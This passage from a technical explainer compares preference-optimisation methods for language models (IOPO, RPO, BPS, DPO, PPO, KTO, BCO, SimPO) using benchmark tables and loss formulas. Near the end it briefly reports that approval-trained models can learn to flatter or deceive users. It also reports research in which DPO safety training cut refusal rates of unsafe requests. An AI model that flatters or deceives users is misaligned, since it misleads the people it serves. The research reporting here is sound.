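Input-output preference optimisation (IOPO), from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, puts both rows into one comparison. If answer y₁ fits prompt x₁ and answer y₂ fits prompt x₂, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IOPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m_1 + m_2)\big]$$

$$m_1 = \beta\,\big(s(y_1 \mid x_1) - s(y_2 \mid x_1)\big), \qquad m_2 = \beta\,\big(s(y_2 \mid x_2) - s(y_1 \mid x_2)\big)$$

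Here, s is the log-ratio, so m₁ and m₂ are the DPO margins for the two rows. Regrouping the same four terms compares each answer under its matching and mismatched prompts.

Adding the margins lets one make up for the other. With margins of 3 and −1, the total is 2 and the loss is 0.13, even though the model ranks the responses in the wrong order for the second prompt. As a separate DPO pair, the second prompt would have a loss of 1.31.

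A 72-billion-parameter model built the training data by changing a prompt's constraints so that the existing answer no longer complied, then writing an answer to the new prompt. Qwen2 7B scored 59.9% with IOPO and 52.7% with DPO on IFEval, a benchmark with constraints that a program can check. Llama 3.1 8B scored 78.2% and 71.5%, respectively. IOPO's gains over DPO on three other benchmarks were smaller, at 0.7 to 3 points.

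Zhang and colleagues also trained DPO on both rows as separate pairs, so it used as much text as IOPO. IOPO still did better, which suggests the extra text does not fully explain its advantage. However, IOPO needed about twice as much memory as DPO, and training took 34 hours instead of 26.

### Reverse preference optimisation: flipping the broken constraints

In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe RPO, a method that takes answers the model has already written and reverses the constraints in the prompt that those answers break. If an answer runs to 250 words, "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words".

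Rewriting the prompt solves a problem with long instructions. Suppose an instruction has six constraints, and answer A meets the first four while answer B meets the last three. A meets more, but preferring it also trains the model to ignore constraints five and six, which only B meets. If the prompt is rewritten so that those two constraints require the opposite, A meets all six and B meets only the fourth.

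Perfect answers are scarce without rewritten prompts. When an instruction had at least five constraints, sampling five answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced a pair with a perfect preferred answer only 23% of the time.

The researchers tested RPO on SysBench, which checks whether a chatbot keeps following its standing instructions over five turns, and on the English and Chinese parts of Multi-IF, which has three-turn conversations. The average scores for Llama 3.1 were:

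| Training | 8B: SysBench | 8B: Multi-IF | 70B: SysBench | 70B: Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 66.6 | 63.9 | 75.6 |
| DPO | 62.5 | 66.7 | 70.6 | 75.9 |
| KTO | 63.3 | 68.8 | 69.0 | 75.6 |
| RPO | 67.1 | 69.2 | 77.8 | 78.2 |

RPO's dataset had 20,000 pairs and DPO's had 5,000, because reversal makes more pairs usable. When both used 5,000 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter RPO model still did better, meeting every constraint in 70.9% of SysBench instructions, compared with 66.7% for the DPO model.

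For KTO, the team simply deleted the constraints that a good answer broke and those that a bad answer met. This works because KTO evaluates each answer separately. In a preference pair, both answers might satisfy the shortened prompt, leaving no basis for preferring one over the other.

Reversing a constraint can also fail. In a manual check of 500 reversed constraints, 8.4% were unusable and another 2.4% had no clear opposite. For example, the software reversed a rule that replies must end with an exclamation mark by requiring them to end with a period, which wrongly excludes question marks.

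### How BPS turns near misses into pairs

In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) write a new prompt that describes what an answer actually does, instead of flipping constraints one by one. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and prepared the data with help from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The starting prompts come from the training set for IFBench, which Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues introduced in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025). Short programs check its constraints, such as using a particular word a given number of times. BPS then works as follows:

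1. Qwen writes three answers to each of 2,000 prompts. An answer is a near miss if it meets at least half of the prompt's constraints but not all of them. There were 2,428 near misses among the 6,000 answers.
2. Gemini explains which constraints a near miss broke and how to fix it, and Qwen writes a correction. If the correction passes every check, it becomes the preferred answer and the near miss the rejected one. This produced 1,443 ordinary pairs.
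3. Gemini summarises what the near miss achieves and excludes any answer that is false, unsafe, incoherent or incomplete.
4. Gemini writes a new prompt that asks for the content, language and format of the near miss. It may not quote the answer or just delete the broken constraints.
5. In a separate check, Gemini confirms that the near miss fully satisfies the new prompt and that the correction is clearly worse. Of 316 candidates, 282 passed and became reversed pairs.

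Most reversed pairs involve layout or required words, and only eight are mainly about content. In one example, the prompt asked which country has the world's largest clock, but Qwen wrote about the world's largest country. The new prompt asks about the largest country and keeps the unusual formatting, including an explanation in Ukrainian.

The final check matters because similar prompts often share acceptable answers. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) builds pairs by modelling this overlap and reports improvements with both DPO and KTO.

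### What the rise from 6.8% to 62.3% measures

Wang and colleagues trained one model on the ordinary pairs alone and another on all 1,725 pairs, both with DPO for 100 updates. They tested whether each model's implicit rewards ranked the answers correctly in 146 new cases. On the reversed preferences, accuracy was 6.8% for the model trained on ordinary pairs alone and 62.3% for the model trained on all pairs. On the original prompts, it was 99.3% and 100%, respectively.

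Implicit rewards measure how training has changed an answer's probability, so this test does not show which answer the model would write. A margin of zero means training left the relative probability of the two answers unchanged. On the reversed preferences, the average margin per token was −0.349 after training on ordinary pairs alone and 0.011 after training on both ordinary and reversed pairs. Adding the reversed pairs therefore mostly stopped training from pushing the model the wrong way, but did not teach it a strong opposite preference.

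The result was similar when another model, Kimi K2.6, wrote and checked the test cases. Accuracy rose from 9.3% to 61.6%, so the improvement does not depend on Gemini's way of writing prompts.

### The effect on the model's answers

The answers themselves improved most clearly on Multi-IF, tested here in eight languages. The table also includes two controls, each with as many reversed pairs as BPS. One shuffled the new prompts among the reversed pairs, so they no longer matched the answers. The other flipped the broken constraints mechanically, much as RPO does.

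| Training | IFBench | IFEval | Multi-IF, turn 1 | Multi-IF, turn 3 | Multi-IF, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.63 | 87.18 | 85.72 | 69.45 | 77.75 |
| Ordinary pairs | 34.39 | 87.36 | 87.21 | 66.14 | 76.38 |
| Ordinary and shuffled pairs | 33.16 | 88.28 | 87.57 | 68.32 | 77.78 |
| Ordinary and mechanically reversed pairs | 32.61 | 88.62 | 86.89 | 69.26 | 78.03 |
| BPS | 35.46 | 90.27 | 87.93 | 70.48 | 79.19 |

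Ordinary pairs improved the first turn of a conversation but made later turns worse. BPS improved every turn. Training on ordinary pairs alone also had the side effect of raising the average length of IFBench answers from 1,584 to 5,920 tokens. With BPS, the average rose only to 2,565.

The shuffled pairs recovered about half of BPS's 2.8-point advantage over ordinary pairs on Multi-IF, even though their prompts were unrelated to the answers. Part of the benefit may therefore come from no longer treating near misses only as bad answers. That change could also reduce likelihood displacement, since the average implicit reward of preferred answers became negative with ordinary pairs but stayed positive with BPS.

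The mechanical control isolates the value of describing what an answer achieves. It did better than shuffling on Multi-IF but worse than BPS on every measure. Its accuracy on reversed preferences was 32.9%, about half that of BPS. Duplicating 282 ordinary pairs left this accuracy at 6.8%, so dataset size does not explain the difference.

The size of the gains is uncertain. BPS led ordinary DPO by 2.9 points on IFEval in the main comparison, but by only 1.0 on average across three training runs. On IFBench, an earlier version of the ordinary DPO model, saved after 60 updates, beat BPS with a score of 36.22. BPS's advantage looks more reliable on Multi-IF, where that earlier version scored only 76.58.

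### Checking the labels with people and function calls

A human audit tested whether people, and not only Gemini, would agree with the reversed labels. Three people judged each of 200 test cases, half from Gemini and half from Kimi. They saw only the new prompt and the two answers, in random order. The majority agreed with the reversed preference in 99% of cases and found 91% of the prompts natural.

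However, all the cases had already passed an AI check, and their quality depended on which model wrote the prompts. When the audit also required that the near miss fully satisfied the prompt and that the prompt did not give away the answer, 99% of Gemini's cases passed but only 67% of Kimi's.

Another experiment tested whether BPS works beyond formatting. The researchers built a new dataset of function calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate other software. For example, a call that looks up the weather in London is wrong if the user asked about Paris, but right for a similar request about London.

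Unlike the ranking test, this test measures what the model writes. Training used 342 ordinary and 51 reversed pairs. The model produced the exact call for the new request 76.8% of the time with BPS and 72.1% with ordinary pairs. It got both requests right 48.9% of the time with BPS and 44.3% with ordinary pairs.

The benefits for longer tasks were mixed. On τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, training with ordinary pairs lowered the score from 49.7% to 40.0%, while training with BPS lowered it only to 47.9%.

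*AgentHER* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole agent runs. It gives a failed run a new goal that the agent did achieve, and keeps the result only if two AI judges are confident that the run met that goal.

### How much does rewriting save?

No person labels BPS's training pairs, but this saves little money at this scale. At Lambert's price of $1 or more per human comparison, 1,725 labels would cost roughly $2,000. BPS also needs about 2,500 calls to a stronger model, which explains mistakes, writes prompts and checks the results. The ability to reuse existing answers in new pairs is more valuable than the money saved.

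Only 12% of the near misses became reversed pairs, and using more reversed pairs would not necessarily help. When they rose from 20% to 30% of the number of ordinary pairs, the IFBench score fell from 35.46 to 32.82.

BPS also relies on programs to check the constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many real requests have no easy check and that checkable ones can seem contrived. A program can check the number of bullet points in a response but not the quality of the explanation in them.

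Developers can also use reinforcement learning where such checks exist. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained the same Tülu 3 SFT model with the same prompts and checks, it scored 85.8% on IFEval after GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and 76.9% after DPO.

*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) combines reinforcement learning with rewritten prompts. The software deletes the constraints that an answer broke and rewards the answer as a response to the shortened prompt. This raised a Qwen model's IFBench score from 29.9% to 40.5%. BPS raised the same model's score from 31.0% to 32.3% on the closest comparable measure. The comparison is loose because the reinforcement learning used 16,000 prompts, compared with 2,000 for BPS, and generated new answers throughout training.

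Rewriting a prompt cannot turn every bad answer into the better one of a pair. For the answer that bread goes stale by drying out to win, the prompt would have to ask for a false explanation. BPS excludes such answers from reversed pairs, so they can serve only as rejected examples. A new prompt, like an altered caption, also cannot show which of two accurate, correctly formatted answers people would prefer.

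## How large are the gains over other training methods?

DPO usually improves the model it starts from, but by less than methods that generate new answers throughout training. In a 2025 comparison on chat prompts, ordinary DPO raised a model's win rate from 27% to 53%, while training with the same loss on newly generated answers raised it to 83%. KTO has often performed worse than DPO in tests by teams other than its developers, though it can use labels that DPO cannot.

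### DPO against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters and, on dialogue, compared it with only a rough stand-in for PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, used models with up to 34 billion parameters and tuned PPO carefully.

On Anthropic's dialogues, GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. PPO's lead was smaller, at 36% to 28%, over iterative DPO, in which the model generates new answers, a reward model labels them and DPO trains on the resulting pairs.

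The gap was much larger on programming problems. Software tests graded the programs, so neither method needed a learned reward model. The table shows the share of problems that Code Llama 34B solved. On APPS, the model had five attempts at each problem. On CodeContests, it wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten.

| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
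| SFT | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | not tested | not tested | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

After ordinary DPO, the model often wrote meaningless code on CodeContests. Iterative DPO did worse than SFT on both benchmarks.

PPO's success depended on its settings. In its basic form, with 64 examples per batch, it solved 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half as many as SFT. Rescaling the training signal raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3% and a slowly updated reference model to 44.4%. A team that tested only the basic version would have concluded that iterative DPO was far better.

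Other work found a smaller difference. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) summarises studies by the developers of the Tülu models, where PPO slightly outperformed DPO on several benchmarks.

### DPO with fresh answers

PPO and ordinary DPO differ in their loss functions and in whether the model generates new answers during training. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated these two differences by varying how often DPO received new answers.

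Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote all the answers it was trained on. In offline DPO, it wrote them before training started. In online DPO, the latest version of the model wrote new answers for every update. In semi-online DPO, the model writing the answers was replaced with the latest version only after a set number of updates.

For maths, a program checked each final answer, and each pair combined a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. For chat, a reward model scored the answers, and each pair combined the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. An older version of GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval 2, and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark.

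| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO scored 5 points higher than offline DPO in maths and 12 to 30 points higher in chat. It did about as well as GRPO in maths, and which of the two did better in chat depended on the benchmark. Training on newly generated answers therefore mattered more than the choice between the DPO and GRPO loss functions.

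The answers did not always have to come from the latest version of the model. In maths, switching to the latest version only every 100 updates gave a score of 58.9. In chat, where 32 updates were enough to go through all the prompts, the same interval made training too unstable.

This fits earlier evidence. In the KTO paper, a simplified version of PPO trained on existing answers did about as well as DPO on most models. Liu and colleagues' *Humanline* paper cites 2024 studies in which online DPO closed much, but not all, of the gap with standard PPO.

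### Why fresh answers might help

Xu and colleagues attribute much of DPO's weakness to narrow data coverage. Suppose the reference model answers the bread question in one of three ways, with a probability of 0.50 for the starch answer, 0.49 for the drying answer and 0.01 for an irrelevant reply. The data contain one judgement, that the starch answer is better than the drying answer.

A policy that gives the starch answer 10% of the time, the irrelevant reply 90% of the time and the drying answer never has a DPO loss of zero, because the loss compares only the two answers in the data. PPO's objective also takes the irrelevant reply into account. This policy's KL divergence is about 3.9, so its penalty is 0.39 when beta is 0.1, compared with 0.07 for a policy that always gives the starch answer. PPO would favour the first policy only if the reward model scored the irrelevant reply at least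 0.36 higher than the starch answer.

Xu and colleagues prove that DPO can end at such a policy, but not that it usually does. In a small simulation, DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23, although that answer was not in the data. PPO's reward model also overrated some answers missing from the data, but the KL penalty limited the effect.

Another explanation is that the answers in the preference dataset do not resemble what the model writes. In a safety test with Llama 2 7B, DPO produced safe answers 55% of the time. The share rose to 72% when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on safe answers from the dataset, which made its output more like the data. Iterative DPO on the model's own answers reached 99.9%, about the same as PPO, although PPO's answers were more helpful.

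Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of freshness better, because even the offline answers came from the model's starting version. But fresh answers also improve coverage, because if the irrelevant reply becomes more likely, the model will start to produce it and the grader can mark it down.

A reward model may also be easier to learn than a policy. Learning to recognise a good explanation of why bread goes stale could take less data than learning to write one. A reward model could then grade new answers correctly even if it was trained on too few preference pairs to teach the policy directly.

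This idea cannot explain the gaps in the maths experiment or on APPS, where a program graded the maths answers and tests graded the code, so neither relied on a learned reward model. It could still matter for chat, where someone has to train a reward model first.

### KTO against DPO

Other teams have reported less favourable results for KTO than Ethayarajh and colleagues did. In Jung and colleagues' tests, for example, DPO did better than KTO on Anthropic's dialogues.

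In the largest comparison, from Google, Spangher and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model more than 3,500 times using 17 methods. For each method, they searched over the learning rate, the strength of the KL penalty and one method-specific setting. They then used a larger Gemma model to compare the trained models' answers to 200 prompts with the SFT model's answers.

| Training | Win rate, Reddit summaries | Win rate, Anthropic's dialogues |
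|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

DPO's lead over KTO was 10 to 12 points. Each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the judge was only about 70% accurate. More importantly, this version of DPO used new preferences collected during training, so the result does not show how KTO compares with ordinary DPO.

PPO's weak result conflicts with Xu and colleagues' findings. Spangher and colleagues tried only a few values per setting and did not focus on the changes that had helped PPO most in the earlier study. Their results also suggest that the range was too narrow, because on all three training tasks DPO did best at the lowest learning rate they tried.

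### Rankings that change with model size

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared several methods on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. The models trained on GSM8K maths problems, using preference pairs made from their own answers. The table shows the percentage of test problems they solved.

| Training | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
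| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| Online reinforcement learning | 32.5 | 58.0 | not tested | not tested |

KTO was 2 points ahead of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and nearly 4 points behind at 7 billion. The lead at 1.5 billion may be chance, because when Li ran each method five times at that size, the gap was only 0.7 points and not statistically significant. At 7 billion, a software fault made repeated runs identical, so they do not show how much the scores vary.

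SimPO, a 2024 relative of DPO, had the most striking reversal, going from worst to best. It has no reference model and compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)$$

Here a_w and a_l are the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected answers, and γ is a target margin. Li set beta to 0.1 and γ to 0.5. To reach the target, a_w would have to exceed a_l by 5, which would make the preferred answer's tokens, on average, about 148 times as likely as the rejected answer's. That gap is extreme, so SimPO's poor results on small models may reflect its settings more than its design.

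Li also gave every method the same learning rate, although KTO's developers recommend a rate 2 to 10 times DPO's. The study therefore does not show whether tuning would remove the reversals. That is plausible, because many reported advantages disappeared when Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each method separately.

The scoring rule also had a large effect. The table counts only answers in the required format. With a looser rule that accepts the right number in other formats, the scores at 7 billion parameters were 85.0 for DPO, 82.5 for KTO and 81.0 for SimPO, so SimPO was no longer the best. At 3 billion, the looser score fell from 62.9 before training to 42.9 after DPO, so the apparent improvement in the table came from better formatting rather than more correct answers.

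Li tested 20 preference losses at 1.5 billion parameters, and none was significantly better than DPO after a correction for multiple comparisons. Even a 4.1-point gain over DPO was not significant, so the experiment could have missed gains of several points.

Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, found that correcting for length reversed the ranking of DPO and SimPO on AlpacaEval 2. On Llama 3 8B, DPO had the higher win rate before the correction, at 39.5% to SimPO's 37.7%. After it, SimPO led by 44.0% to 41.8%. The ranking reversed in the same way on Gemma 2 9B.

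Sun's own method adds a penalty on the reference model's most likely answer, but only while the policy still favours the rejected answer over the preferred one. It raised the corrected win rate on Llama to 46.4%. Sun tuned the method's settings on the same benchmark, which may exaggerate the gain.

Improvements on one task also don't reliably predict improvements on others. Li's 1.5-billion-parameter models differed by only about half a point on a harder maths benchmark after training on GSM8K. In Lanchantin et al., online DPO on chat alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, while training on chat and maths together raised it to 57.3.

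### Binary classifier optimisation

Binary classifier optimisation (BCO), which Jung and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the same good-or-bad labels as KTO and treats training as ordinary classification. The loss is −log σ(r − δ) for a desirable answer and −log σ(δ − r) for an undesirable one, where r is the answer's implicit reward, including the factor of beta, and δ is the reference point.

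For two answers to the same prompt, the sum of these losses is always greater than DPO's loss:

$$-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) \;<\; -\log\sigma(r_w - \delta) \;-\; \log\sigma(\delta - r_l)$$

If a = r_w − δ and b = δ − r_l, the left-hand side is the logarithm of 1 + e^(−a−b). The right-hand side is the logarithm of (1 + e^(−a))(1 + e^(−b)), which expands to the same terms plus e^(−a) and e^(−b), both positive. Reducing BCO's loss therefore lowers an upper bound on DPO's loss.

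The extra terms are smallest when a equals b, which puts δ halfway between the two rewards. In practice, BCO uses the midpoint between the average rewards of the desirable and undesirable answers in a batch:

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar r_{\text{desirable}} + \bar r_{\text{undesirable}}\big)$$

In the bread example, the rewards were 0.2 and −0.3, so δ is −0.05. Each answer has a BCO loss of 0.576, for a total of 1.15, compared with a DPO loss of 0.474.

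KTO's reference point comes from mismatched pairs of prompts and answers and cannot be negative. Suppose a good answer and a bad one have both become less likely, with rewards of −0.2 and −0.7. KTO's reference point is at least zero, above both rewards, while BCO's is −0.45, between the two.

Like DPO, BCO keeps a high weight on examples that the policy gets badly wrong. It can therefore learn more from difficult examples than KTO can, but wrong labels harm it more.

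### Learning one person's style

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, compared BCO and KTO on a task with no natural preference pairs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to write like a particular user, treating that user's texts as desirable and other people's as undesirable.

CoPE is a DPO-based method that creates its own rejected answers for each user. The model's output was scored from 0 to 1 on how many words it shared with what the user had actually written.

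| Training | Abstracts | Reviews | Topic posts | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the user's texts | 0.378 | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.203 | 0.510 |
| KTO | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.269 | 0.191 | 0.491 |
| BCO | 0.373 | 0.315 | 0.272 | 0.197 | 0.507 |
| CoPE | 0.392 | 0.335 | 0.281 | 0.205 | 0.519 |
| C-BPO | 0.398 | 0.353 | 0.291 | 0.215 | 0.539 |

BCO did slightly better than KTO on every task, but neither did as well as SFT. A likely reason is that other people's reviews were labelled as undesirable even though they weren't bad, so training against them also discouraged features that all good reviews share.

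Ma and colleagues' method, C-BPO, corrects for this overlap:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell^{+}_{\text{user}} + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\max\big(0,\; \ell^{-}_{\text{others}} - \alpha\,\ell^{-}_{\text{user}}\big)$$

Here ℓ⁺ is the average BCO loss when the texts count as desirable, and ℓ⁻ is the average when they count as undesirable. The setting α is an estimate of how much the user's style overlaps with other people's. Subtracting part of the user's own ℓ⁻ offsets the pressure against features the user shares with others.

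The scores measure shared words, not whether users liked the results. CoPE also used different rejected answers than KTO and BCO did, so its lead does not show that DPO's loss is better for this task.

### Single labels for diffusion language models

Some language models generate text by diffusion instead of one token at a time. LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, starts with every token of the answer hidden and reveals them over several steps. As with image generators, nobody can compute the exact probability of a finished answer.

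Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, adapted KTO to this model. Their software hides a random number l of an answer's L tokens and measures how well the model predicts them:

$$B(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L}{l}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} \log \pi(y_i \mid x,\, y_{\text{visible}})\right]$$

The average estimate over many random choices of which tokens to hide is a lower bound on the answer's log-probability. For example, if the software hides 4 of 10 tokens and their log-probabilities add up to −3, the estimate is −3 × 10/4 = −7.5. The difference between the policy's estimate and the reference model's replaces KTO's log-ratio.

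The team also replaced KTO's mismatched pairs with a simpler reference point, the average of these differences in the batch. Removing this reference point lowered the win rate by 5 to 9 points in three tests.

GPT-4o mini compared the trained model's answers with the original LLaDA's. With ties split equally, the trained model won 65.9% of comparisons on a dataset of about 14,000 labelled answers and 62.3% on UltraFeedback. After training on UltraFeedback, its GSM8K score rose from 79.5 to 82.8, but its scores on four other benchmarks changed little.

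LLaDA 1.5, which was trained with a DPO-style loss on about 350,000 pairs, had win rates of 57.2% and 60.3%. The comparison does not show that KTO is better, because the models were trained on different data. The KTO models were trained and tested on the same two datasets, which probably gave them an advantage.

Jindal and colleagues point out that KTO needs half as many passes through the model per example as paired DPO. But a pair contains two answers, so the number of passes per answer is the same. In practice, KTO can use less memory or fit twice as many examples in each batch.

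### What each method costs to run

In its full form, PPO uses four models, while DPO and KTO use two. Suppose each model has 8 billion parameters, and training takes 16 bytes per parameter while a frozen copy takes 2. PPO then needs about 288 gigabytes of memory for its two trained models and two frozen ones. DPO needs 144, or 128 if the software stores the reference model's log-probabilities in advance. These figures leave out temporary values, which also take a lot of memory.

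Online DPO loses part of this saving because it has to generate answers and have a reward model or program grade them. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 processors for training and at least 8 more for generation. DPO still uses less memory than GRPO during each update because it trains on only two answers per prompt instead of a larger group.

Semi-online DPO can also save time. The generating model stays the same for several updates, so it can generate many answers in parallel while training continues.

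Li's measurements show how much sampling costs. The 7-billion-parameter runs trained only a small set of added parameters, a technique called LoRA.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters, processor-hours | 7 billion parameters, processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.23 | 5.5 |
| DPO | 0.33 | 6.0 |
| KTO | 0.38 | 7.7 |
| Online reinforcement learning | 2.8 | not tested |

At 1.5 billion parameters, one reinforcement learning run cost as much as eight DPO runs. KTO took longer than DPO, probably because its mismatched pairs need extra passes through the model.

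Tuning can cost more than the final run. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried six values of beta with four learning rates, which takes 24 runs. At Li's speed for DPO on the 7-billion-parameter model, those runs would take 144 processor-hours and cost about $430 at Li's price of $3 per hour. On a fixed budget, a team can try many more settings with DPO than with online training, which partly makes up for DPO's lower peak performance.

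### Where DPO fits in current training

Reinforcement learning has replaced other methods in much of the training for tasks with checkable answers. Lanchantin and colleagues link the wide use of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to its success in training reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. GRPO beat DPO in Pyatkin and colleagues' tests of how well models follow precise instructions.

DPO can still be useful as a stage before reinforcement learning. In Olmo 3's single-run tests, reinforcement learning reached a higher score when it started from the DPO model instead of the SFT model. A short DPO stage also takes little compute compared with reinforcement learning.

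## What can go wrong when a model is trained this way?

DPO can make a preferred answer less likely even while its loss falls, and it can exaggerate a slight bias in the data, such as a preference for longer answers. Both problems come largely from the loss function, and developers can often reduce them by changing the loss function, choosing different pairs or stopping training earlier. A model trained on users' approval can also learn to flatter or deceive them. This problem comes from the labels, and the safeguards in the main study did not reliably prevent it.

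### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. The table shows two updates to the answers about stale bread, with beta at 0.1.

| Update | Starch (preferred) | Drying (rejected) | Log-ratios | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | −40 → −38 | −42 → −45 | +2 and −3 | 0.5 |
| Displaced | −40 → −43 | −42 → −50 | −3 and −8 | 0.5 |

Both updates give a loss of 0.474, but the bottom one makes the starch answer about 20 times less likely. All the probabilities must add up to 1, so the probability taken from these two answers goes to others, whose quality the loss does not measure.

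Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability shifts to answers that are just as good, such as a reworded explanation about starch, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones.

The researchers first produced this drop in the preferred word's probability in a very simple setting. A model read one statement and had to say in a single word whether it agreed. After a round of SFT on the preferred word, they trained the model with DPO on a single pair of words, one preferred and one rejected. The table shows the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs.

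| Model | Preferred word, rejected word | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mainly "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

The reversals happened when the two words had similar meanings. A language model stores a vector for each word and scores the word by how well its vector matches the model's internal state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves that state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never".

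Suppose each vector has two numbers, the first of which measures agreement. "No" is (−2, 1), "Never" is (−3, −1) and "Yes" is (2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 2). A small step in that direction changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" in proportion to 0, −5 and +4. This lowers the loss by raising "No" relative to "Never", but "Yes" gains the most because the subtraction removed the disagreement that "No" and "Never" share.

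For longer answers, the same analysis leads to a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H(y) is the sum of the model's internal vectors over an answer's tokens, then

$$\text{CHES} = H(y_w)\cdot H(y_l) - \lVert H(y_w)\rVert^2$$

A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly. Razin and colleagues sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. The log-probability of the preferred answers rose in groups with low scores, but fell further the higher a group's score was.

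### How training to refuse weakened refusals

The same team then used DPO to teach two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a refusal always ranked above an answer that complied. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. In those pairs, a reward model picked the better one.

After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the requests in the training set, down from 74.4%. Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on requests outside the training set. The training did not reward helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

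Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall and raised the refusal rates. The problem returned when the researchers kept more than about 15%. Adding an SFT term to the loss to make the preferred answer more likely also prevented the fall, but it raised refusal rates less.

DPO's loss allows displacement, and pairs of similar answers trigger it. IPO has the same weakness. Razin and colleagues did not test KTO, though a high learning rate can have a similar effect in KTO training.

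### Smaug and other remedies

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed changing the loss in *Smaug* (2024). Their method, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s(y_w) - s(y_l) - \lambda\max\big(0,\,-s(y_w)\big)\big]\Big)$$

Here s is the log-ratio and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The healthy update in the bread example has no penalty, so its loss stays at 0.474. In the displaced update, s(y_w) is −3, so with λ at 5 the part in square brackets becomes 5 − 15 = −10, and the loss rises to 1.31. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes the method as preventing the preferred answer's likelihood from falling.

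The Smaug team blamed displacement on pairs with nearly identical wording. In Razin and colleagues' tests, however, the number of edits separating two answers did not predict displacement, while the CHES score did.

Throwing away 95% of the pairs is expensive if people labelled them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) instead uses the difficult pairs for SFT and the rest for DPO. On UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B, this worked better than adding an SFT-style term to DPO's loss.

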